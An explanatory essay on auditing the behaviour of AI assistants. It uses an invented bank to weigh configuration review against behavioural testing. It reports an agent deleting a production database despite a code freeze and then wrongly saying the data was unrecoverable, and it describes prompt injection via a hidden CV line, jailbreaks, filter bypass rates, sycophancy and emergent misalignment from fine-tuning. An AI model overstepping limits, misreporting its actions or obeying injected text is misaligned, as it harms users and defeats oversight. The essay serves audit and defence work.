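# Auditing the behaviour of AI systems: testing guardrails and the limits of configuration review

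## What does it mean to audit how an AI system behaves?

Auditing the behaviour of an AI system means checking, independently and on evidence, what the system does when people use it, and comparing that with rules set in advance. Most of these systems are assistants built on a large language model, a program that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Companies and public bodies offer such assistants to customers and add safeguards to them. An organisation can switch on and document every safeguard and still run an assistant that does what its rules forbid. Auditors know this problem from other settings, such as an accounts department with an excellent procedure that nobody follows. It is less clear what it means for a language model to follow a procedure.

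Take an invented bank. Its customer assistant answers questions about accounts and can refund fees, and the bank has given it four written rules:

- never disclose another customer's data;
- never give individual investment advice;
- never refund more than £50 without staff approval;
- never reveal its internal instructions.

The payment tool's code enforces the refund cap. The advice rule exists only as a sentence in the assistant's instructions. The bank has also bought a content filter from a vendor and put it on the strictest setting.

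### The layers a request passes through

Suppose a customer of the invented bank asks for an £80 fee back and, in the same message, asks whether she should move her savings into a certain fund.

Her message first goes through the input filter, which is separate software, usually a classification model, that scans text before the main model gets it. Amazon sells one, and AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists what its content filter looks for: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and "prompt attack", meaning attempts to manipulate the model. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the strictest setting blocks anything the filter classes as harmful, even with low confidence, and lets through whatever it classes as harmless. A polite question about savings belongs to none of the six categories, so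 a filter of this kind should not stop it at any strength. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, which uses a bank as its example, shows that the operator can define investment advice as a separate forbidden topic, in up to 200 characters with up to five sample phrases, but the invented bank has not done this.

The system prompt comes next. It contains the operator's standing instructions, and the model receives it before the user's text. An example in the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, begins with a statement that the model is a helpful financial assistant. The customer's message follows in the same stretch of text, and the model processes the two together.

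The model has also been trained to refuse some requests. After initial training on very large amounts of data, developers train it further on sample answers and human preferences, partly to curb harmful outputs. The invented bank took no part in this training, which is common. NIST notes that one organisation often trains the model and another builds the application. A developer training a model for millions of users has no reason to teach it one bank's £50 limit, and may be willing to let it discuss funds.

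The assistant often needs facts that the model never learned, such as this year's fee schedule. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds passages in a store of documents and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who can edit those documents can therefore add text to that input.

Tools are ordinary programs that a model can call. The model writes a request, and the tool carries it out if its permissions allow. A model that acts through tools and works from the results is an agent. When the invented assistant requests an £80 payment, the payment tool's code compares the amount with the £50 limit, finds no staff approval and blocks the payment, whatever the customer wrote and however the model interpreted it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends setting such limits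 outside the model because an attacker who misleads it could, at worst, do anything its tools can do.

The assistant's reply passes an output filter, which checks it much as the input filter checked the customer's message. The £80 request goes to a member of staff for approval. Human approval is a layer like the others, but it varies more than most because the person may study each request or may approve them all without reading them closely.

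Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four points at which the company's filters can scan: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. A guardrail that an operator assigns to an agent replaces the one on the underlying model instead of adding to it. In Microsoft's example, the violence filter is set to High on the model and to Low on the agent, with nothing set for tool calls. The agent then runs on Low, and no filter scans its tool traffic for violence. The names of the settings can also be unclear. AWS uses "High" for the setting that blocks most. Microsoft describes High as flagging only the most severe content and, in the same line, as the most restrictive level, which is hard to reconcile.

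In the invented case, code enforces a hard limit on the refund. The only guardrails on the savings question are one sentence in the system prompt and any reluctance the developer trained into the model.

### Guardrails and the ways past them

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop an AI system from producing a forbidden output or taking a forbidden action. Vendors tend to use the word only for their filter products. The wider sense is more useful to an auditor because it also includes trained refusals, written instructions, tool limits and human approval, and any of these may be the only measure enforcing a given rule.

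A bypass is an input, or series of inputs, that leads the system to do something a guardrail should have prevented. It does not require an attacker. If the invented assistant answers the savings question by recommending the fund, the customer has bypassed the advice rule without knowing it existed.

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to drop its restrictions. For example, a homework helper is told to give hints but never full answers. A pupil claims to be the teacher, and the helper writes out the solution.

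Prompt injection occurs when an AI system treats text it is processing, such as a web page or a document, as an instruction. David C gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies. The recruiter typed nothing unusual and may never see the line. According to NIST, many such weaknesses arise because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, which engineers largely fixed by making the database treat data and commands differently. A language model has no such distinction to enforce because it only predicts the next fragment of text, so prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

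Sources define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. NIST classes a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, but it also recognises "direct" prompt injection, in which that same user's text overrides the operator's instructions. Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that NIST had wrongly classified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The UK government's *AI Insights*, in a version from March 2026, defines jailbreaking as targeting the model's internal workings and prompt injection as targeting its output. For an audit, it matters more whether the offending text came from the user or from a third party's document that the system picked up, because different layers defend against each. An auditor who compares two vendors' figures for "prompt injection" should first find out what each vendor counted.

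### Criteria, evidence, findings, independence

*Audit*, from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces ISO's definition of an audit as a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence, evaluating it objectively and determining how far the facts meet the criteria. An organisation may audit itself or have outsiders do it. The definition comes from a standard on managing physical assets and is not specific to accounts or software. ISO published the fourth edition of its general auditing guidance, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), in May.

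Criteria are the rules or standards against which the auditor judges what happened. The invented bank's criteria start with its four written rules, but these need to be more precise before anyone can apply them. For example, the bank forbids only individual investment advice, while the sample definition that AWS offers covers inquiries as well as recommendations, and one of its sample phrases asks whether stocks are a better investment than bonds. The bank's assistant could presumably explain the difference between a stock and a bond without breaking the rule, but an auditor who used the AWS definition would mark that answer as a failure.

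The evidence is a record of the assistant's conversations, its calls to the payment tool, and the refunds that went out. The people who built the system determine whether such a record exists. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" to mean the features and processes of a system that make an audit possible. An assistant that keeps no log of its tool calls has little auditability.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) defines a finding as a gap between the criteria and the condition of the thing under review. "The assistant seems unreliable on investments" therefore becomes a finding only when the auditor can compare the advice rule with a recorded conversation in which the assistant told a customer which fund to buy.

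The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair unbiased work. The team that wrote the invented bank's system prompt should test it, and AWS provides a test window for this, but the test is not an audit because the team is not independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as proof that auditors must be independent and must disclose their conflicts of interest. It also warns against criteria that turn into box-ticking. A check that records only "Content filter enabled: yes" would be an example.

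### Design and operation

Financial auditors examine whether a control would meet its objective if it worked as described, which is called design effectiveness, and whether it does work as described over time, which is called operating effectiveness. The same distinction applies to guardrails, which are controls in the auditor's sense. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard that US auditors of listed companies follow when they examine controls over financial reporting, defines both kinds of deficiency in Appendix A. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would miss its objective even if it operated exactly as designed. A deficiency in operation exists when a properly designed control does not work as designed, or when whoever performs it lacks the authority or competence to do it well.

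The refund cap shows the difference between deficient design and deficient operation. Suppose the invented bank wants a human to check before any customer gets back more than £50, but the code checks each refund separately. Two refunds of £40 would then return the £80 fee with no human involved. The design is deficient, even though the code ran correctly. If the code instead added refunds together, but an update last month had switched the check off, the problem would be in the operation. The operation would also be deficient if the staff member who receives the £80 request had no authority to refuse it.

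The distinction between a deficiency in design and one in operation is less clear for the advice rule. If the assistant recommends a fund in three conversations out of a hundred, this could be a deficiency in operation, because the instruction was clear and the model did not follow it. It could also be a deficiency in design, because the bank relied on a single sentence to a model that was always going to follow it most of the time rather than every time. The classification affects the remedy, since an operating deficiency leads to a rewritten prompt and a design deficiency to another layer of control. David C's argument supports calling it a design deficiency when a hostile user or document is involved, because an instruction alone was never an adequate control if the model cannot reliably tell instructions from other text.

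The bank's rules also all use the word "never", which is stricter than audit practice. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite some deviations, because internal control provides reasonable assurance, not certainty. The bank has to decide, preferably before testing, whether one lapse in a thousand conversations is a failure.

To test whether a control is designed effectively, the PCAOB expects the auditor to question staff, observe operations and inspect documents. To test whether it operates effectively, the PCAOB also expects re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. The nearest equivalent for an AI assistant is to send it realistic requests and record what it does. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor may not infer that a control works merely because no errors have turned up in the accounts. Similarly, a bank cannot conclude that its assistant gives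 no investment advice merely because no customer has complained about such advice.

### Settings, documents and behaviour

A behavioural risk is one that an auditor can confirm only by observing how the system responds to real or realistic inputs. Unlawful investment advice from the invented assistant is such a risk, because the same settings can produce different answers to differently worded questions. BareMetalCyber's *Certified*, an audio course for an AI auditing exam, explains to beginners that users can manipulate a model through prompts even when it is fully patched and securely hosted.

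Two other kinds of work, configuration review and document review, come more naturally to most auditors. A configuration review inspects a system's settings, instructions, permissions and versions without running it. A document review covers documentation of intent, which consists of the policies, design papers, system descriptions and vendor statements that set out how a system should behave. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* draws much the same distinctions for conventional computer networks. It defines testing as exercising a system under specified conditions to compare actual with expected behaviour, and examination as inspecting and analysing the system. According to the guide, reviewing documents establishes that direction and guidance exist, but not that anyone has implemented the controls properly.

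In the same guide, NIST recommends combining testing with examination, because testing is often narrow in scope for lack of time and is less likely to uncover weaknesses in policy and configuration. In the invented refund cap example, an auditor who only sent messages to the assistant might never think to ask for £40 twice, but a colleague who read the payment code would see that it checks each refund on its own.

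## Why do some AI risks appear only when the system runs?

The code behind the invented bank's refund cap gives the same result every time, but no part of the system executes the rule "Never give individual investment advice". The model breaks the rule and the rest of its input into tokens (word fragments) and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The rule makes a recommendation less likely, but how much less depends on the customer's wording, the rest of the input and the model's training, and nobody can work that out by reading the rule.

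The rule also needs interpreting. Suppose a customer asks what a friend with £20,000 and ten years to retirement should buy. A bank can ask an employee whether she would count that as individual advice and hold her to her answer. The model will generate a fluent answer to the same question, but that answer does not guarantee how it will apply the rule in the next conversation.

### Instructions, documents and earlier messages share one input

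A model has no built-in way to tell instructions from other text, so developers try to compensate by training it to give priority to instructions, marking outside text as data and scanning for suspicious content. David C regards these measures as ways to reduce the risk of prompt injection, and warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, similarly concludes in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse and that such systems cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones.

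Earlier messages matter for the same reason. A chat application normally sends the model the whole conversation so far with each new message, so the tenth answer depends on the nine exchanges before it. GAO's list of known attacks includes gradual steering, in which an attacker moves towards harmful content in small, apparently harmless steps. A customer can also do this unintentionally. At the invented bank, she might spend six messages describing her savings and plans, and then ask, "So which one?" Naming a fund would then be a natural continuation of the conversation, whereas an auditor who sends only the last question may get a refusal.

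Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, failed in this way in July 2025. xAI said that it normally evaluated the underlying model and then tested the complete chatbot, including its system prompt, against a range of simulated X users. Late on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the model added obsolete instructions to Grok's input. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts that the next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

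xAI's statement, which Engadget quotes at length, blames three of the added lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and a careful reader might have stopped at that. The other two told it to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply like a human without repeating what the post had already said. A bank could put much the same into a style guide. In a thread full of hate speech, however, matching the tone meant producing more of it, and xAI found that the lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values.

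Even with the full text, xAI's engineers had to run experiments on it to find the lines responsible. Comparing the complete input with the approved version on the night of 7 July would still have revealed the obsolete instructions, though probably not their effects.

A week later xAI described a related problem in Grok 4, a newer model. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the model searched the internet when asked for its surname and picked up a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The meme was on the web, so a review of xAI's own settings would not have covered it.

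### One request can get several answers

Most systems draw each token partly at random from the likely ones, rather than always taking the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are chosen. At temperature zero, the program should always take the most probable token. A random seed, the starting number for the draw, determines the particular result.

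*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested whether models refuse the same request consistently. Four small open models each received 876 harmful requests, 20 times per request, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. At temperature zero, it still changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero to tiny differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic and to inconsistent labelling by the grading model, so some of the instability was in the measurement.

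When he looked more closely at one of the models, the instability was mostly in cases where the line between allowed and forbidden was unclear. Requests for copyrighted text were unstable in 89% of cases, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. The invented bank's advice rule looks more like the copyright case, since reasonable people disagree about where individual advice begins. The percentages may not apply to the larger commercial models that a bank would probably use. But if the bank's assistant recommended a fund in three out of every hundred such conversations, a single trial would have a 97% chance of missing the problem.

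### Training can weaken refusals that nobody meant to touch

Companies often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A bank might use past customer conversations to teach the assistant the bank's tone and products. The system prompt and filters stay the same, but the model's internal numbers change, and its trained refusals depend on those numbers.

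In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open chat models on five datasets with no harmful purpose, producing 138 versions. They sent each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the compliance rate rose by at least ten percentage points. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 0.7% of the requests before fine-tuning. Among its versions whose refusals weakened, those trained with the lighter of two methods complied with 34% to 59%, and those trained with the heavier method complied with up to 84%.

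Training on general instructions and sample answers usually weakened refusals. Training on school mathematics problems usually did not, although in one model it raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training on the same model and data with a different random seed, compliance typically differed by about 5 points and once by 26. Two models whose training records differed only in the seed could therefore behave quite differently.

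The team also looked for the cause inside the models. They trained a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138. The models still held the information needed to recognise a harmful request, but they refused less often. A vendor therefore cannot establish that a model will refuse forbidden requests by showing that it can recognise them. The models had at most 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the rates are weak evidence about the largest systems.

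### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mentioned. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming tasks in which the sample answers contained insecure code that users had not requested and were not warned about. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. A comparison model fine-tuned on secure code did not show it.

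The share of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was about 20% on eight questions the team picked afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping earlier avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They therefore see it as an avoidable result of overtraining.

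Other teams have found the same effect using different data and tests. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models built to show it, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material respectively. On questions outside those fields, they gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time. The training data need not be malicious. In *Position* (2026), 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after fine-tuning on scatological ones.

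These percentages are not directly comparable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that reported rates vary with the questions, the judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. They tested eight models and 13 datasets on about 3,200 items and found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. One might become more deceptive and another more abusive, which the overall rate would not show.

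An auditor who asks only standard questions can miss misbehaviour that appears when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen if bad examples slipped into a company's training data. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer like a piece of code, a model trained on a mix with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. In another experiment, they trained the model on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, and it still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the original training data.

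A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer conversations has no reason to include deliberately bad answers, so its situation is closer to that of Cao and colleagues than to Betley's. Its more likely problem is probably weakened refusals. Conditional misalignment is harder to find because the tester has to guess which feature of the training data triggers it.

### Changes that look good separately

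In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI had a rule against this in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, "generally looked good", and that a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

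OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

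The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training uses to make some answers more likely than others. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

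This incident suggests that running the system is not enough. OpenAI ran the model many times, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy, so the good results were about other behaviour. The people who noticed something did so by talking to the model. Documents would have helped even less, because a software inventory that listed "ChatGPT, GPT-4o" would have been equally accurate before and after the update. This is one reason to test again when a vendor changes a model.

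Parts that work correctly on their own can also fail in combination, even when nobody has retrained anything. Suppose the invented bank's search component correctly finds a fund brochure, and its model correctly summarises whatever the search returns. A customer who asks about her savings might then receive the brochure's sales pitch as the bank's own recommendation.

### When the output is an action

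A wrong answer in a chat window has no effect until somebody acts on it. An agent's tools can run each command as soon as the model writes it, so a mistaken command can take effect before anyone reads it.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which barred changes to the live system, and had repeated the instruction in eleven all-caps warnings. According to SaaStr, the agent's database queries came back empty, and it then ran destructive commands on the production database, which held the live data. The commands deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

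Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data. He called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). In SaaStr's more detailed account, the customer says Replit's design offered no way to enforce a freeze. The freeze existed only as text in the model's input, much like the invented bank's advice rule, but the agent had real access to the database.

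Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones to "prevent this categorically", as quoted by The Stack. According to Replit's documentation, the published application and the editor now use separate databases, so later development changes do not directly modify live data. This puts the limit in ordinary software, as David C recommends. Replit also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without putting their code at risk. SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

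When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked and that the data could not be restored. He then restored the data, so the agent was wrong about a simple technical fact. Its claim to have panicked, which press reports repeated as a confession, could also be wrong, because a model generates accounts of its own motives in the same way as its other text. Investigators should look for the cause in the logs of commands and results.

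### Risks that need no conversation

The most important fact in the Replit case was that development and production shared one database. Anyone who had checked the connection settings could have found this out before the agent ran, but Lemkin's team had never imagined that the two would be the same.

An auditor can check many risks in an AI system by reviewing its settings and records. A retention setting determines how long the invented bank keeps its conversation logs, and the auditor can check it against the oldest record in the store. A permissions list shows who can edit the system prompt or add documents to the search component. To find out where customers' data goes, the auditor can read the vendor's contract and compare it with the hosting region and the network records. Ordinary software enforces these settings the same way for every customer, which is also why auditing standards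 allow lighter testing of automated controls.

Asking the assistant about such matters would produce worse evidence than looking them up. Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether he could recover his data. Replit's documentation now lists the recovery period for production databases as 7 or 28 days, depending on the customer's plan. An auditor who doubts the documentation can check it with a trial restoration.

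Inspecting a system's configuration can settle only part of some risks. A permissions list shows whether an agent can delete live data, but auditors would have to test the agent, perhaps hundreds of times, to learn how often it would do so despite being told not to. The database's owner can remove the permission without waiting for the result.

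## What can a configuration review establish, and where does it stop?

An afternoon's configuration review at the invented bank could show that the content filter exists and that the assistant's messages pass through it. It could also show which model version the bank requests from its vendor, what the system prompt contains today and which employees can change it. The auditor can read the payment tool's code to work out the largest refund the assistant can make without staff approval.

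A configuration review provides its strongest evidence when a control is missing or disabled. Finding a filter switched off is nearly conclusive because it cannot block anything in that state, so the auditor can report it without running any test conversations. The PCAOB notes that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. Showing that a filter works takes more than finding it switched on, since that setting shows only that the filter could have operated.

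The PCAOB also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking staff produces the least, followed by observation, inspection and re-performance, which produces the most. A configuration review is inspection, so it ranks second-highest. For automated controls, however, auditors have a recognised method for relying mainly on inspection after an initial test.

### Testing an automated control once

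Suppose a bank's software calculates the interest on savings accounts. The auditor tests the calculation in one year and so establishes a baseline. In later years, she may conclude that it still works without repeating the test. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking, and paragraphs B28 to B30 of AS 2201 give the reasoning:

- An entirely automated control does not generally break down through human failure.
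- The company's general IT controls, which cover program changes, access to programs and computer operations, are effective, and the auditor keeps testing them.
- The control has not changed since the baseline. It may also depend on files, tables and parameters, such as a table of interest rates, so these need to be intact too.

The argument also needs the premise that what the control did with the test transactions shows what it will do with all the others. The PCAOB leaves this unstated, presumably because it is rarely in doubt for ordinary software. AUASB (2021), the Australian auditing standards board, comes close to stating it when it lists the benefits of IT for internal control, which include that IT can "consistently apply predefined business rules" and that it lowers the risk of someone circumventing a control.

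This reasoning is sound for an interest calculation. Approving an AI assistant on its settings and a single test means applying the same reasoning to a guardrail made of a language model, either the main model following its system prompt or a separate model acting as a filter.

### The same premises applied to a language model

Auditors worry about human failure because of its effects, and a model can produce similar effects even though it does not get tired or approve a refund as a favour to a friend. An older text of ISA 315, an international auditing standard, on the site of Chartered Accountants Ireland, describes manual controls as less reliable than automated ones because people can more easily bypass, ignore or override them. An auditor therefore cannot assume that staff apply a manual control consistently. The invented bank's advice rule has the same weaknesses, since a customer's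 wording can bypass it and the model may not follow it. The PCAOB lists a control's complexity, and the significance of the judgements needed to operate it, among the factors that affect its risk. Applying the advice rule is almost entirely a matter of judgement, much like following an instruction given to a call-centre employee. To check whether the employee followed that instruction, an auditor would listen to a sample of her calls.

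General IT controls raise a different problem. The hypothetical bank may control edits to its system prompt very well, but the model belongs to a vendor, so the bank also depends on the vendor's change controls. PCAOB procedures for outside providers let an auditor use a report by the provider's own auditor. A report that describes the controls without testing them is not evidence that they operate effectively. With a good report, the premise could hold for a hosted model.

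Even then, general IT controls would protect the advice rule less than they protect the refund cap. These controls stop unauthorised people from altering a program. This is enough for the payment tool, because a customer cannot change the cap by typing a message. But a customer who types a message to the assistant needs no special access to add text to the same input that contains the advice rule.

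Auditors also have difficulty establishing that a hosted model has not changed. Vendors typically let customers request a fixed version by name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that developers, researchers and regulators rely on these versions, although a provider may change the software and hardware that run the model, or modify the model itself in response to new jailbreaks. Third parties mostly do not check for such changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists ways a deployed model can change, including fine-tuning, a new system prompt and quantization, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. An auditor who writes "unchanged since last year" is claiming that none of these changes has happened.

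Behaviour does shift without notice. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, and recorded the refusals. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more of the material related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 started to refuse material about medication abortion. Dai and colleagues describe both changes as unannounced and suggest links to current events, but they could not establish the cause from outside. A bank that recorded only the model's name would not have noticed either change.

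Some changes to a model are detectable at low cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that can detect a single step of fine-tuning by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. It works only where the provider releases these probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, they were available for 23% of the reachable endpoints. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can do better by checking whether the model file is identical to last year's.

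The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when program changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor does not let customers modify the source code. The bank cannot modify a hosted model either, but the vendor can change it without the bank installing anything.

The assistant also has no close equivalent of the rate table. An auditor can compare this year's interest rates with last year's line by line, but the advice rule depends on everything in the model's input, including the customer's messages, which differ in every conversation. New data can also make an unchanged control ineffective. In the PCAOB's example, a control designed on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts stops being effective once someone posts a credit. The invented bank might have a similar problem if it tested its assistant in English and customers then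 started writing in Dutch.

The most serious failure is in the unstated premise that an unchanged configuration produces consistent behaviour. Even if the bank ran its own copy of an open model, froze the file and never touched the system prompt, the assistant could still refuse a request on Monday and answer it on Tuesday, or refuse one wording and accept another. With ordinary software, an auditor can read the code to see which inputs the program treats alike, then test one of each kind. Nobody can identify those groups of inputs by reading the advice rule, and better change management would not help.

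### The refund cap and the advice rule

Suppose the invented bank has repaired its refund cap, so the code now adds up a customer's refunds for the month and compares the total with £50. The auditor finds this comparison in the code. She checks that the limit in the settings is 50, that the assistant has no other tool that can pay out money, and that only authorised staff can approve exceptions. Then she asks a test copy of the assistant for an £80 refund and confirms that the payment tool blocks it.

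One test is enough here because the code puts £80 and £800 through the same comparison. She might add £50 and £50.01, since programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. The following year, she can confirm from the change records that neither the code nor the limit has changed, and rely on her earlier result. The cap also meets the PCAOB's criteria for benchmarking because she can match it to a defined program, the program rarely changes, and a reliable record shows when the current version went live.

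The auditor then turns to the advice rule. The rule is in the system prompt, the prompt matches the approved version, and only two people can edit it. She asks the assistant whether she should move her savings into a certain fund, and it declines. But she has tried only one wording, once, which is little evidence of how the assistant would respond to a customer who asks what a friend should buy, or to one who has already spent six messages describing her finances. She can report that the bank has forbidden individual investment advice and has instructed the model accordingly, but she has no basis for reporting that the assistant never gives such advice.

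### Filters at a fixed setting

The bank might respond by relying on its content filter, set to its strictest level. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this approach on three large, unnamed cloud platforms. The researchers turned on every safety filter relevant to harmful content or prompt attacks, set each to its strictest level and used the same underlying model throughout. They then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones, and finished before 10 March 2025.

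*Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026), a newer and much larger comparison, names the products. Sendín tested four guardrail products for the consultancy ML6, at default or near-default settings, on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of which were harmful.

| Comparison | Product | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, input filters at strictest setting | Platform 1 | 41–47% | 0.1% |
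| | Platform 2 | 9% | 0.6% |
| | Platform 3 | 7% | 13.1% |
| Sendín, default or near-default settings | AWS | 67.3% | 6.9% |
| | Azure | 36.2% | 10.9% |
| | Cisco | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| | Google | 15.4% | 15.5% |

A configuration review of the three platforms Unit 42 tested would have recorded the same settings for each, with all filters on and at their strictest. Yet one platform missed more than 40% of the malicious prompts, and another, Platform 3, wrongly blocked about one in eight harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were mathematics questions. A bank whose customers ask about interest calculations would want to know that before choosing the strictest setting.

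Both comparisons have weaknesses. Unit 42 chose malicious prompts that had already worked as jailbreaks, so they were harder than average. Its figures for Platform 1 are inconsistent, so the table gives a range. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products, and Sendín has worked with Cisco, whose product had the best combined score in his test. He also left the products at or near their defaults, so a customer might get better results by adjusting them. The rates describe only the prompts tested, and the products have probably changed since Unit 42's test.

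Unit 42 also found that, with the input filters off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts. Harmful content still got past the output filters in five, one and six cases on the three platforms. Most of the protection in that experiment therefore came from the model's training, which does not appear in the filter settings and which later fine-tuning can weaken.

For a bank, a test built on financial rules is more relevant. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned more than 150 policy documents into over 100,000 harmful and harmless examples and ran 19 guardrails on them at their default configurations. The finance examples cover matters such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail caught 53% of the harmful ones, and its combined score implies that it also wrongly flagged some of the legitimate ones. Microsoft's Azure Content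 Safety caught none of the harmful finance examples. Its list of categories, mainly hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, was enough to predict that result, but nobody could have worked out Amazon's 53% by reading its settings.

A filter's results can also depend heavily on the subject. ShieldGemma 2B, a small open filter from Google, caught none of the harmful finance examples in Kang's test. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), it blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries and only 1.3% of legitimate ones. The medical test measured the filter together with the model behind it, so the subject may not explain the whole difference. In the same medical test, OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of the harmful queries and almost none of the legitimate ones.

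Research from the second half of 2026 shows similar trade-offs. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models. One of the better balanced models missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open filters on 13 datasets. The filters missed 46% to 59% of what they should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the rest. These figures are averages over very different kinds of attack, so they do not predict any one assistant's error rate.

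Kang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could change a filter's decision without touching its settings. They took harmful examples that five of the most advanced filters had all caught and added text designed to mislead the filters. Averaged across subjects, the most robust filter then missed about 20% of these examples and the least robust missed about 93%. Access controls on the filters could not prevent this, because the attacker only needed to write a message.

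### Hard limits and interpreted rules

The best argument for relying on configuration is that the model's behaviour matters much less if ordinary software limits what it can do. This argument works for some of the invented bank's rules. For example, the bank can restrict the assistant's lookup tool to the logged-in customer's records. If the model has no other source of customer data, it cannot disclose another customer's balance, however cleverly someone asks, because it never receives that balance. An auditor can establish this by inspecting the permissions and running a few tests.

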